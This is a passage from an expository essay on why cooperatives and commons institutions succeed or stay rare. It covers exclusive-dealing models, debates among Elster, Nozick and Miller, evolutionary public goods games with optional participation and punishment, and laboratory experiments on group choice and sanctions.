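| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits proportional to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
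| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local groups nested in larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common when each feature was present than when it was absent, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for every feature except nested groups. Success was most strongly associated with monitors who answer to the users. For example, in one forest in Nepal, households paid and supervised two guards themselves. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

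These are associations, and the cause may sometimes run the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those in poor condition were more likely to have guards, probably because villagers hire guards when they see a forest deteriorating. Cox and colleagues also relied on each case's author to judge success, and they interpreted the principles as making success more likely, not guaranteeing it. Some critics think fines are unnecessary where people have strong ties, as in a district of Zimbabwe where villagers preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus over water.

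This is consistent with Olson, who allowed that coercion could make a large group act, but it also shows that members can supply the coercion themselves. Someone still has to watch and punish, and each member can leave that work to others. Laboratory experiments with sanctions test whether people will take on this burden. In some communities, watching takes almost no effort. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water a single section of land at a time, so everybody can see who is taking water.

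The boundaries that protect these communities also limit their growth. Inshore fishing villages control the catch mainly by keeping outsiders away. Good outside options can also weaken cooperation. A study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where links to towns and markets were closer, and Cox and colleagues point out that people who depend less on a shared resource have less at stake in looking after it. The freedom to leave a bad institution, which the optimists count on, may also make people less careful members of a good one.

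## The view that incumbents keep cooperatives small

People who hold the third view deny the optimists' last premise, that rivals cannot stop a better system. They think incumbents can keep cooperatives small without coercing anyone. *From Here to There* (Elster 1989) retells a case that Mill, himself an optimist, came across. When the plate-lock makers of Wolverhampton, in the English Midlands, formed a cooperative, the local employers sold locks at a loss to ruin it. Mill sent the cooperative £10. He wrote that he did not want to protect it from fair competition, but that a long contest of losses would crush the side with less money, whatever its other merits.

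### Contracts that shut out a newcomer

Selling at a loss is expensive, and an incumbent may do better by paying customers to promise to buy from nobody else. American judges have treated several arrangements of this kind as exclusionary. The aluminium company Alcoa had electricity companies promise not to supply rival aluminium makers. The Lorain Journal, a newspaper, refused advertisements from businesses that dealt with its competitor.

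In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi, of the University of Chicago, argued that a seller cannot profit from contracts meant only to shut out a rival. Suppose three bakeries buy flour from the only mill in their district, which makes a profit of $4,000 a year from each. A cooperative mill would charge less, which would be worth $5,000 a year to each bakery. The bakery's gain is larger than the old mill's profit because the bakery would save on the flour it already buys and also benefit from buying more. Each bakery would want $5,000 a year to give up the cooperative, but the old mill would lose money if it paid more than $4,000.

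That holds if the cooperative can open with a single customer. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed that the answer changes if a newcomer needs a minimum amount of trade to cover its costs. Say the cooperative needs two of the three bakeries. The old mill can pay two of them $5,000 each to sign for the year, spending $10,000 to protect $12,000 of profit. Together the three bakeries lose $15,000 and receive $10,000, and the one that got no offer bears the $5,000 difference. Each bakery that signs takes trade away from the cooperative and so harms the other bakeries, and the mill does not have to pay for all of that harm.

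The mill may not even need to spend $10,000. A baker who expects the other two to sign knows there will be no cooperative whatever he does, so he loses nothing by signing and will do it for a dollar. If all three think this way, the mill keeps the district for $3. If each expects the others to refuse, each does better to refuse too, because a baker who signed would be stuck with expensive flour while the others bought it cheaply. Whichever expectation the bakers share therefore proves correct. All three would prefer that everyone refuse, but none of them can bring that about alone.

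The mill can also approach the bakers one at a time, with everybody able to see who has signed. If the first baker refuses, the mill can still pay the other two $5,000 each and come out ahead. His refusal would not bring about the cooperative, so he signs for nothing. The mill now needs one more signature. If the second baker refuses, the mill will pay the third $5,000 to protect $8,000 of profit on the two who are still free. So the second baker signs for nothing too.

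Rasmusen and colleagues give an example with 100 customers, in which the incumbent must sign 90 of them to keep a rival out. It earns 10 from each customer, and each would lose 14 by missing the rival's lower price. Paying all 90 would cost 1,260 to protect a profit of 1,000. But the incumbent can pay 70 customers 14 each, at a cost of 980. It would then be willing to pay the last 20 it needs. The remaining 30 customers can see this, so they sign for nothing.

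### How customers can resist

If the three bakeries could sign only as a group, they would ask for $15,000, and the mill would not pay that to protect $12,000. A law requiring the mill to offer everyone the same terms would have a similar effect, because $5,000 for each of the three also comes to $15,000. The mill could then get them to sign only if the bakers accepted a poor offer out of fear that the others would. If the bakers can talk to each other, they can agree to turn down a dollar, but two of them may break a non-binding agreement if the mill privately offers them $5,000 each.

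Landeo and Spier (2009), in another paper called *Naked Exclusion*, tested this in the laboratory. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk reduced exclusion and led sellers to make more generous offers. When the seller could offer different terms, exclusion was more common even though the buyers could talk, and sellers responded to the talking by favouring some buyers to divide them. In the working-paper version, Landeo and Spier (2007) also found that secret offers weakened the seller, presumably because buyers who cannot see what others have accepted have less reason to give up.

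Customers also differ in size. Suppose one bakery buys three times as much flour as each of the other two, so that the cooperative can open with that bakery alone but not without it. Buying off the big bakery would cost the mill $15,000 of its $20,000 profit, leaving it $5,000. It earns more by approaching the small bakeries first. Each signs without payment because, if either refused, the mill would do best to buy off the big bakery, and no cooperative would open. Once both have signed, the mill lets the big bakery leave for the cooperative and keeps $8,000. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, prove more generally that a rival can enter the market while the small customers remain tied to the incumbent without compensation. A cooperative in that position cannot grow until the contracts expire.

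These models describe an ordinary firm entering a market, but they also apply to a cooperative that needs a minimum number of customers or workers. For example, a hospital could block a cooperative clinic by paying two of a town's three nurses to sign long contracts just before the clinic opens. A cooperative may still be harder to shut out than an ordinary firm, because its future members have to meet and agree on terms to found it, and people who can do that can also agree not to sign the incumbent's contracts. The incumbent therefore has the best chance of shutting out a cooperative before its future members have organised.

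It is unclear how often firms manage this. In a reply to their critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stress that such contracts are normally unprofitable and work only under limited conditions, including that newcomers need a minimum scale. Ramseyer and Rasmusen later judged in *Exclusive Dealing* (2014) that some, but not all, models of harmful exclusion are plausible enough to be useful in court.

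### Nozick's challenge

Exclusive contracts might explain why customers stay with an incumbent, but they do less to explain why workers so rarely start their own firms. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that efficient worker-run firms should be easy to start, because investors will lend to anyone who can repay them with interest. He rejects the possible socialist objection that investors as a class have reason to deny a rival system money, arguing that investors act in their personal interests and not for their class. He adds that even if investors did refuse, American unions had enough in their treasuries and pension funds to start many such firms, and workers without business experience could hire someone to set up the firm and hand over control after a year.

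Nozick thinks cooperatives could survive even if they were less efficient. Suppose a conventional factory pays $20 an hour and a less efficient cooperative can pay only $18. Workers who value a say in running the factory at more than $2 an hour will still join, and sympathetic customers may pay a little extra for the product. If too few people do either, that suggests few want workers' control at that price. Nozick suggests that many workers prefer to leave the risk to others. For example, when Ford lost money on its Edsel car, the people who built it did not have to pay back part of their wages.

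Elster accepts that capitalists rarely act for their class, but says that a local group's interest can override an individual's. The Wolverhampton employers feared losing their workers or having to pay them more, not worker ownership in the abstract. This also fits Olson's argument, since a few employers in one town are the kind of small group that manages to act together. Suspicion can do as much damage as hostility. If a supplier thinks the bank will refuse to help a cooperative, it will insist on cash on delivery, and a bank that expects this will offer worse credit. Elster guesses that such discrimination has been quite important, but says nobody can estimate its effect even roughly.

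### A cooperative on its own

Elster's larger reply is that a cooperative may do badly in a capitalist economy even if an economy made up of cooperatives would do well. He guessed that worker-owned firms employed less than 1% of the workforce in most capitalist countries, and he thought their isolation might be part of the reason. People may want to work in a cooperative only if they have seen one. Cooperatives may also attract impractical people because they are rare, which is a form of adverse selection. He compared this to Tocqueville's remark that love marriages in aristocratic societies often turned out unhappy because it took two stubborn people to defy convention, not because love is a bad basis for marriage.

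Elster gives most attention to externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people who had no part in it. Capitalist firms impose some on cooperatives. Because wage labour and outside capital are always available, a successful cooperative can turn into an ordinary firm in the ways that Potter and Ben-Ner described. Elster calls these opportunistic externalities. The members in Ben-Ner's account, for instance, could gain by hiring wage workers only because other firms had already set a market wage. Another type is the collective-bargaining externality. The economist Peter Jay had argued that an economy of cooperatives would end the struggle between unions and employers, and with it the choice between high unemployment and rising inflation. A single cooperative cannot demonstrate this, because the economy around it still needs unions.

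Other externalities are benefits that a cooperative creates but cannot keep. Members who help to run a firm learn how to run one, and when they leave for a conventional firm, that firm gets their training for free. If a cooperative produces $100 a day per member and also gives each member training worth $10 a day to a later employer, a conventional firm producing $105 could drive it out of business, although the cooperative's total contribution to the economy is $110. Elster calls this the entrepreneurial externality. He considers it and the opportunistic kind the most important, but admits that the case for the entrepreneurial one is somewhat speculative. He is more doubtful about the political externality, the idea that members of cooperatives become better citizens, because people have limited free time.

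With externalities like these, workers might all prefer an economy of cooperatives and still never get one. Suppose everyone would earn 10 if all firms were cooperatives and 8 if all were conventional, but workers who formed the first cooperative in a conventional economy would earn only 6, so nobody would go first. The government's remedy would depend on what workers in the first conventional firm in a cooperative economy would earn. If they would earn 9, nobody would want to start one, so a temporary subsidy could establish the cooperative economy. If they would earn 11, the cooperative economy would break down unless the law permanently restricted conventional firms. Elster calls the first case an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma. A permanent restriction would be hard to reconcile with voluntary participation, because it would stop people from leaving cooperatives for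 jobs they preferred.

### Whether markets are neutral

Elster took the prisoner's dilemma from the political theorist David Miller, whose *Market Neutrality and the Failure of Co-operatives* (1981) criticised libertarians like Nozick. As Miller describes their argument, the market lets people form whatever kind of firm they like, so if capitalist firms predominate, either most people don't want the risks of ownership or these firms are efficient enough to pay workers for giving up control.

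Miller replied that the market makes it hard for cooperatives to survive, so their rarity does not show what workers want. Much of the difficulty is raising capital. Workers who invest their savings in their employer can lose their savings and their jobs at once. A cooperative could instead sell non-voting shares to outsiders, but Miller doubted that anyone would want them if other investments were available. He cited research that found British footwear cooperatives short of capital, and similar evidence from France.

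The libertarian philosopher David Gordon answered Miller in *Miller on Market Neutrality, Co-operatives and Libertarianism* (1983). Gordon accepted that cooperatives would struggle in a free market but denied that this counted against libertarianism. An employer might want every employee to earn at least £10,000 a year, and Gordon thought Miller would find it hard to explain why this wish matters less than the wish to work in a cooperative. If only economically feasible wishes count, Miller's own account of why cooperatives fail seems to exclude the wish to work in one.

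Because Miller's argument does not need a hostile incumbent, it applies more widely than the story of the locksmiths, but it is harder to tell apart from the claim that cooperatives are simply worse at raising capital. The non-voting shares are the clearest case of a handicap that comes from the economy around a cooperative. They look unattractive because investors can buy ordinary shares instead, which they could not do in an economy of cooperatives.

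### Telling this view from plain inefficiency

The fate of the Wolverhampton cooperative fits both explanations. It survived the employers' price-cutting, but then demand fell for its plate-locks, which had earned 18 to 32% profit, leaving only common locks, which earned about 9%. A private owner would probably have dismissed the surplus men, but the members kept making locks for stock until their money ran out.

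Elster concluded that nobody knew whether cooperatives were rare because they were worse or because of their surroundings. He thought justice should then decide in their favour, as it had when countries extended the vote without proof that this would improve decisions. But the two explanations make different predictions. The law professor Henry Hansmann attributes the rarity of worker ownership to the cost of making decisions together, as the Independent Institute's *Why Shareholder Firms Tend to Persist Over Worker-Owned Models* explains. If Hansmann is right, worker ownership should flourish where the owners do similar work, as it does in law firms owned by their partners. If incumbents are the problem, cooperatives should be rare where a newcomer needs a large share of the market and customers are too scattered to act together. Both explanations predict few cooperatives in large factories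 with many kinds of worker, so a better test is industries where the work is uniform but newcomers need to be big.

Price and credit data would also help test this view. If incumbents undersell cooperatives, prices should drop when a cooperative opens and rise again after it closes. If lenders discriminate, cooperatives should pay more for credit than conventional firms with the same assets and record, though lenders may also charge them more out of ordinary caution.

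If isolation holds cooperatives back, they should last longer in clusters. *Blooming Together or Wilting Alone* compares the two most successful networks, Mondragon and Italy's La Lega, and finds that they developed similar institutions independently. The similarities suggest which supports might matter, but cooperatives may also cluster because a region suits them. Elster noted that isolation can even help, because a lone cooperative may attract unusually motivated workers and can copy the innovations of capitalist firms.

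A government could learn more by subsidising cooperatives for ten years and then stopping. If they remained common, they had needed help to get started but could then compete without it. If they declined, the cause could be inefficiency or Elster's prisoner's dilemma, in which workers abandon cooperatives one firm at a time even though all of them end up poorer.

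## Models in which people may decline to take part

The three views disagree about what happens when people are free to stay out. Evolutionary game theorists have studied this freedom in isolation. In the ordinary public goods game, where everyone has to play and copies whoever earns more, contributors die out. In 2002 Hauert and colleagues changed one rule, letting people stay out for a small, safe income.

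### Contributors, free riders and abstainers

Their model has a large population with three types of people. From time to time, N people picked at random get an invitation to play. The abstainers among them decline and earn the safe income, σ. The other S people play, and n_c of them put a dollar into the pool. The pool grows r times and the S players share it equally. Each player's gain or loss on the dollar is then:

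- contributor: r·n_c/S − 1
- free rider: r·n_c/S
- abstainer: σ

If only one person wants to play, there is no game and she earns σ too. People choose their type before they know who else is in the group, and nobody can tell who the free riders are.

The safe income σ must satisfy 0 < σ < r − 1, so that abstaining earns more than joining a group of only free riders, who earn nothing, and less than joining a group of only contributors, who earn r − 1 each. Most of the examples below use groups of five, contributions that triple, and a safe income of $1, so each member of a group of five contributors earns $2.

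### Why the three types chase one another

Suppose nearly everyone contributes. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 60 cents of her dollar, so free riders earn 40 cents more and others copy them. As free riding spreads, earnings from the game fall towards zero. Abstainers still earn $1, so people start copying abstainers instead.

Once most people abstain, the groups become small. If 90% of people abstain, a participant who finds anyone to play with has exactly one partner about 85% of the time. In a pair, each contributed dollar triples and returns $1.50 to the person who gave it.

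| In a pair | Partner contributes | Partner free rides |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Free ride | $1.50 | $0.00 |

Contributing now pays better than free riding, whatever the partner does. It does not yet pay better than abstaining, since a contributor paired with a free rider gets only 50 cents. But free riders earn less than contributors at this stage, so they dwindle faster. Once more than about a third of the few remaining participants contribute, contributors earn more than abstainers. Contributors then multiply, the groups grow back to five, and free riding pays again. The three types therefore replace one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

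People make a net gain on their own contributions in any group with fewer than r members. With the numbers used here, contributors do better on average than free riders whenever more than about 46% of the population abstains. If r is 2 or less, even a pair is too large for people to gain from their own contributions, and they abstain most of the time, with short bursts of cooperation.

Contributors can spread even though the free rider in every mixed pair earns a dollar more than her partner. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the two groups of ten described earlier, contributors averaged $2.40 and free riders $1.60 because most contributors were in the same group.

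When groups are small, chance alone can bring contributors together. If half the participants contribute and everyone is paired at random, a quarter of the pairs have two contributors, a quarter have two free riders, and half have one of each. Contributors average $1.25 and free riders 75 cents. Large random groups all have nearly the same mix, so contributors lose this advantage.

### Everyone ends up with the abstainer's income

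Voluntary participation prevents universal free riding, but in the long run it leaves no one better off than an abstainer. When r is above 2, the population repeats the same cycle indefinitely, and cooperators, free riders and abstainers all earn σ on average over time.

This follows from the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. After a full loop every share is back where it started, so each type's gap must have averaged zero, and all three types must have earned the same on average. Abstainers always earn σ, so the other two types also average σ. Here σ is $1 a head, in a population that could earn $2 a head if everyone contributed. Hauert and colleagues compare the players to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who lives in a country where people must run to stay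 in the same place.

Averaged over the loop, about 46% of people abstain, 27% contribute and 27% free ride. If the safe income rises to $1.50, the share of abstainers stays the same, but contributors rise to 40% and free riders fall to 13%. Participants have to earn as much as abstainers on average, so when abstainers earn more, more participants have to contribute.

Suppose the safe income is the wage at an exploitative firm and the game is a cooperative with no way to deal with free riders. The cooperative would never disappear for good, but over time its members would earn no more than the firm's workers, and nearly half the population would work for the firm at any given time. If the firm raised its wage, the cooperative members' earnings would rise by the same amount.

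The cycle takes different forms when people learn differently or live in fixed neighbourhoods. If people always switch to whatever currently pays best, the swings die down and the three types settle into a steady mixture. On a grid where people play with their neighbours and copy them, contributors can cluster. Hauert and colleagues found that, with a safe income of 1, contributors on the grid survived whenever r was above 2, compared with about 3.9 when everyone had to play. But when r was only a little above 2, the population averaged less than the safe income, so people would have been better off without the game.

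Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase Transitions and Volunteering in Spatial Public Goods Games*, studied a similar grid with groups of five. With compulsory play, contributors died out when r was below about 4.5. With voluntary play, all three types coexisted for r between 2 and 4.6. Small clusters of free riders formed among the contributors, abstainers replaced the free riders, and contributors then replaced the abstainers. Above 4.6, contributors did well enough on their own that abstainers died out.

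### Adding people who punish

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) adds a fourth type, punishers, who contribute and then pay 30 cents to fine each free rider in their group $1. Punishers do well when they are common. A free rider in a group with four punishers gets $2.40 from the pool and pays $4 in fines, while each punisher makes $1.10. But a lone punisher among four free riders loses $1.60 while each of them loses only 40 cents, so punishing is very hard to start in a population of free riders.

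Contributors who do not punish are the other difficulty. They benefit from punishment without helping to carry it out, so they are free riders of a second kind. If there are no ordinary free riders, they earn exactly what punishers earn and can replace them by chance alone. Ordinary free riders can then return because nobody is left to punish them.

When new behaviours appear only rarely in a population of 100 people, almost everyone is the same type at any given time. The table gives the percentage of time the population spends in each state. In a uniform population, contributors and punishers each earn $2, abstainers earn $1 and free riders earn nothing, and the last column is calculated from these earnings.

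| Version of the game | Punishers | Other contributors | Free riders | Abstainers | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% | $1.26 |
| Voluntary, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% | $1.81 |
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | $0.00 |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine abstainers | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% | $1.56 |

The population in the first row earns slightly more than the safe income because the rule that everyone averages σ holds exactly only in a very large population. The much larger gain in the second row comes from punishment.

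The results depend on how easily the population leaves each state. When everyone free rides, a single abstainer has about a 25% chance of being copied until the whole population abstains. From there, a single contributor and a single punisher each have about a 7% chance of taking over, which is low because the first participant has nobody to play with. If the contributor takes over, free riders soon return and the loop starts again. If the punisher takes over, the population stays in that state for a long time, because it leaves only if a contributor who doesn't punish takes over by luck, which has a 1% chance. In the compulsory game nobody can abstain, so a population of free riders is stuck.

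Fining abstainers makes a punishers' regime harder to start but more stable once it exists. A lone punisher among abstainers spends her money fining them, and her chance of taking over falls from 7% to 0.5%. Participation in this version is no longer voluntary in the sense used here, and the population cooperates less. Fining contributors who fail to punish makes little difference, because they can be identified only when the group includes a free rider, and punishers, non-punishing contributors and free riders are rarely present together.

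Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, found a way to make such fines work. In their model, some people pay into a punishment fund before the game starts, as households in one Nepalese forest paid for guards. This makes it possible to identify people who haven't paid even when nobody free rides. If the fund fines only free riders, its supporters dominate the population a seventh of the time. If it also fines people who contribute but don't pay into the fund, its supporters dominate practically all the time. A fund that costs each member 70 cents leaves $1.30 out of the $2, which is still more than the abstainer's $1. Ordinary punishers, who have no fund, would keep the whole $2 when there was nobody to fine, but their dominance occasionally breaks down. Neither kind of punishment became established when people had to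 play.

Voluntary entry also helps when a separate authority punishes free riders. If everyone has to take part, such an authority may be able to protect a society of contributors but fail to reform a society of free riders unless its penalties are very heavy. According to *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, lighter penalties are enough when people can stay out, because free riders lose ground to abstainers and contributors can then start again. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* describes an authority that charges everyone who enters and turns away those who won't pay. It compares this arrangement to marriage, which people are free to decline but which binds them once they have made the vow.

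Some groups choose their members instead of fining them. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulates people who look at the reputations of a group's members before deciding whether to join. Cooperation could not last if the group took everyone who applied, but it could if every existing member had to approve each newcomer. This result counts against the cooperative movement's principle of open membership, and against the hope that a cooperative will quickly absorb its rivals' members.

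### Who is allowed to punish

In the 2007 model only contributors punish, and they mainly punish free riders. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, let anyone punish anyone. A person may contribute, free ride or abstain, and may or may not punish each of those three types, which makes 24 possible strategies. On average over 100,000 random choices of the model's costs and benefits, people contributed 34% of the time when nobody could punish, 87% when only contributors could punish free riders, and 34% when everyone could punish everyone.

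Punishment in this wider model protects whichever strategy is already common. Abstainers who punish contributors stop cooperation from restarting, and free riders who punish abstainers stop people from opting out. Everyone would be better off if nobody punished, but anyone who stops punishing while others continue becomes easy to displace.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, trace the disagreement to whether abstainers can punish or be punished. If they can do neither, nine strategies remain, and cooperation is about as common as in the 2007 model. It collapses only when abstainers are involved in punishment. They also point out that the original set of strategies favoured cooperation. Two of its four types contribute, compared with eight of the 24, so even random copying would produce more contributors with the original set.

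Which version of the model fits depends on the activity. Someone who stays home from a hunt cannot see who slacked off and has little reason to punish anybody. Employers who refuse to join a cooperative may well see it as a threat, as the Wolverhampton lockmakers' rivals did when they sold at a loss to ruin the lockmakers' cooperative. Such employers resemble Rand and Nowak's abstainers who attack contributors, and in that setting the freedom to stay out does little for cooperation. The 2007 result holds only if outsiders and the group leave each other alone.

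### When abstainers affect the group

People who decline to take part can change what a group has to share without meaning to. A patient who pays for private treatment shortens the queue at a public hospital, while an expert who leaves a study group takes her knowledge with her. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, added this effect to the model with punishers by letting each abstainer increase or reduce the shared pool by a fixed amount.

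When abstainers had no effect, punishers dominated the population more than half the time if r was at least 2. If each abstainer added $1, an r of about 1.4 was enough, and if each took $1 away, r had to be above 3. With r at 3 and a safe income of $1, punishers dominated 86% of the time when abstainers had no effect and 88% when they helped. When abstainers did harm, punishers dominated 13% of the time, and everyone abstained 85% of the time.

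The harm comes when cooperation has to restart. Two contributors in a group with three abstainers would make $2 each. If each abstainer takes $1 from the pool, the contributors make 50 cents each, less than they would get by staying out.

Help from abstainers can also backfire. When the safe income was only 50 cents and each abstainer added $1, free riders dominated the population the entire time. A single abstainer among four free riders gives each of them 25 cents and keeps 50, so people copy her. But with two abstainers and three free riders, each free rider gets 67 cents, and abstaining no longer pays. The abstainers' help keeps free riders from dying out, so contributors never get a chance to spread. Punishers could prevail only if the safe income was above about 60 cents.

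In all these versions, staying out has to be worth something for cooperation to last. When abstainers lost money, free riders took over in the great majority of cases, whether abstainers helped the group or harmed it. The model suggests that people with no tolerable alternative will find it harder to build a cooperative institution, even though they need one most. Agreements among states also depend heavily on whether outsiders can enjoy a benefit they did not help provide.

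### Promises that people can walk away from

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked what happens to promises to cooperate when people can still leave. In their two-player game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, she loses 1 and the other gains 2. Either player can call the game off, and then both get a safe income between 0 and 1. Before playing, each decides whether to accept a commitment. If both accept, they pay a small cost, but the commitment doesn't bind them.

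People accepted the commitment somewhat more often when they could leave, but accepting it did not lead them to cooperate. When the commitment cost anything, cooperation fell to almost nothing and most people left. More people left when the safe income was higher. The number of people who sign up for a cooperative may therefore be a poor guide to how many will do any work.

Rewards for keeping the commitment helped, but their effect depended on who qualified. When only people who cooperated got the reward, a payment of around 0.75 was enough to make cooperation common at a low safe income. When people who left without cheating also got the reward, some signed up, left, and took the money. But this looser rule made people better off overall when the safe income was high and there was little money for rewards, because it let them take a good alternative.

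### Imitation, mixing and rare experiments

People in these models copy successful behaviour. They don't care about fairness or plan ahead, even when a copied habit will eventually ruin everyone. This makes the return of cooperation more impressive, but it also means the models leave out the deliberate founding of institutions. Members of a real cooperative can read about earlier failures and write rules against free riding from the start.

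Most of the models also assume that groups form at random, so contributors can't look for one another or avoid a known free rider. Mill and Tiebout had much more freedom in mind. The grid models relax the assumption a little, and contributors do better in them. Experiments in which people choose their group relax it much further.

The figures for punishers assume that people rarely try anything new, so each new behaviour either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. This helps punishers in the voluntary game, because they nearly always start among abstainers, when there are no free riders to fine. In the 2007 study, computer simulations gave similar results when about one switch in a hundred was random. When people experimented much more often, punishers did better in the compulsory game too. Free riders kept appearing, so punishers always had someone to fine and contributors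 who did not punish could not replace them. The finding that compulsory play ends in complete free riding therefore depends partly on the assumption that people seldom experiment. The results also depend on population size, since the same model gives no clear answer for an infinitely large population.

Two further assumptions limit how far the models apply to institutions. First, the models assume that a pair of contributors earns as much per head as a group of fifty. This allows a few people to restart cooperation, but it suits a babysitting circle better than an irrigation canal, which two people could not dig. Second, they assume that abstainers receive an income that nobody else controls. An exploitative employer, by contrast, profits from the people who stay and can raise their pay, or threaten them, when a cooperative starts to recruit.

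## Experiments in which people choose their group

Real people plan ahead, hold grudges and care about fairness, so they might not cycle through the strategies as simulated players do. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested for this cycle with 280 biology students in twenty groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six students from a group. Each of the six could take a safe €1.25 or enter a public goods game. Those who entered then chose whether to put in €1.25. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.6 and shared it among everyone who had entered.

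For the first seven rounds the experimenters showed the students false decisions that made one type of behaviour seem the most common. In the eighth round, much as the model predicts, the students most often chose to stay out after seeing mainly free riders, to contribute after seeing mainly abstainers, and to free ride after seeing mainly contributors. From then on they saw true results, and over 50 rounds the most common behaviour changed in the predicted order more often than not.

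In the last thirty rounds, participants stayed out about 32% of the time, contributed 30% and free rode 38%. The model had predicted that they would stay out at least 42% of the time. Contributors earned an average of €1.32 a round and free riders €1.46. Everyone would have earned €3.25 if all had entered and contributed. Cooperation survived, but contributors earned little more than they would have by staying out, as the theory predicts.

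Having an outside option may also change what people expect of those who join a group. In the experiment in *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration*, a group succeeded only if enough members contributed. When people could choose to work alone instead, groups succeeded more often and average earnings rose. Optimists were more likely to join, and some pessimists who would otherwise not have contributed expected more of partners who had chosen to join.

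### When anyone may enter

Semmann's students could decline to play but could not pick their partners. In *Mobility and Cooperation*, Ehrhart and Keser (1999) let people move between groups. Ten separate populations of nine students played for 30 rounds, each starting in groups of three. Before every later round, a student could stay, join another group or found a new one. Moving or founding cost 5 units, half of what each student received per round. Everyone could look up each group's past contributions. Larger groups got more in total from each unit contributed, so the nine would have done best by forming one group and contributing everything.

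In Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, students could switch groups or found new ones, and they were all in one group in only about 7 of the 30 rounds. They contributed 5.17 of their 10 units on average, which is fairly high for a game without sanctions, but no group stayed stable. A group with high contributions attracted newcomers, and then its contributions fell. The more generous members left for smaller groups, and the free riders followed them. Students founded 32 new groups. In 21 of these, the founder contributed all 10 units while still alone, despite getting back less than they put in. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal to other contributors.

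These students could see which group had better terms and paid to move there, but their arrival made the terms worse. Contributors do better when they have some say over who joins them. Talbot Page, Louis Putterman and Bulent Unel (2005) let players rank one another as partners and grouped people who ranked each other highly, which allowed high contributors to stay together. In a game Page and Putterman ran with Matthias Cinyabuguma, a majority could expel a member, and contributions rose almost to the maximum.

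Jason Aimone and colleagues (2013) tried a less direct kind of screening. Their players could join groups in which money members kept was worth less than usual. If a kept dollar is worth only 75 cents, for example, someone who contributes everything loses nothing by joining, while someone who keeps everything loses a quarter of it. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and members came out ahead even though the sacrifice itself produced nothing. As in Nakamaru and Yokoyama's simulations, though, cooperation depended on keeping some people out.

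### Choosing between groups with and without sanctions

A group can safely admit free riders if they stop free riding once they join. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment on whether people would choose a group that could make them stop. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in detail.

The 84 participants played 30 rounds of a public goods game in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round everyone chose between an institution without sanctions and one in which members could punish or reward one another. Each person received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions within each institution by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning institution could spend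 on sanctions. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target 1. After each round everyone saw anonymous records of what each person in both institutions had contributed and earned.

Each member earned 52 tokens a round in a fully cooperative group and 40 in a group of free riders. With a multiplier of 1.6, even someone in a pair got back only 0.8 of each token she contributed. Contributors therefore could not recover by playing in very small groups, which is how they recover in the evolutionary models.

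Only 37% of participants chose the sanctioning institution in the first round. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the other institution, but punished so heavily that they earned less, 38.1 tokens against 44.4. About one participant in eight both contributed at least 15 tokens and punished people who contributed little, and this minority made free riding unprofitable. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning institution earned more than free riders in the other one, and people moved to the sanctioning institution.

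In the last round, 93% of participants chose the institution with sanctions, and they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens. Gürerk reports that the few people left in the institution without sanctions contributed nothing. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, put those people's average contribution at 3.2 tokens in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

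About 80% of those who switched to the sanctioning institution raised their contribution, and 27% went from contributing nothing in one round to contributing everything in the next. Most newcomers (63%) also started punishing immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. Like Ostrom's villagers, they enforced the rules on one another. Punishing cost them less over time because there was less to punish, and in the last ten rounds contributors who punished earned only 1.3% less than contributors who did not.

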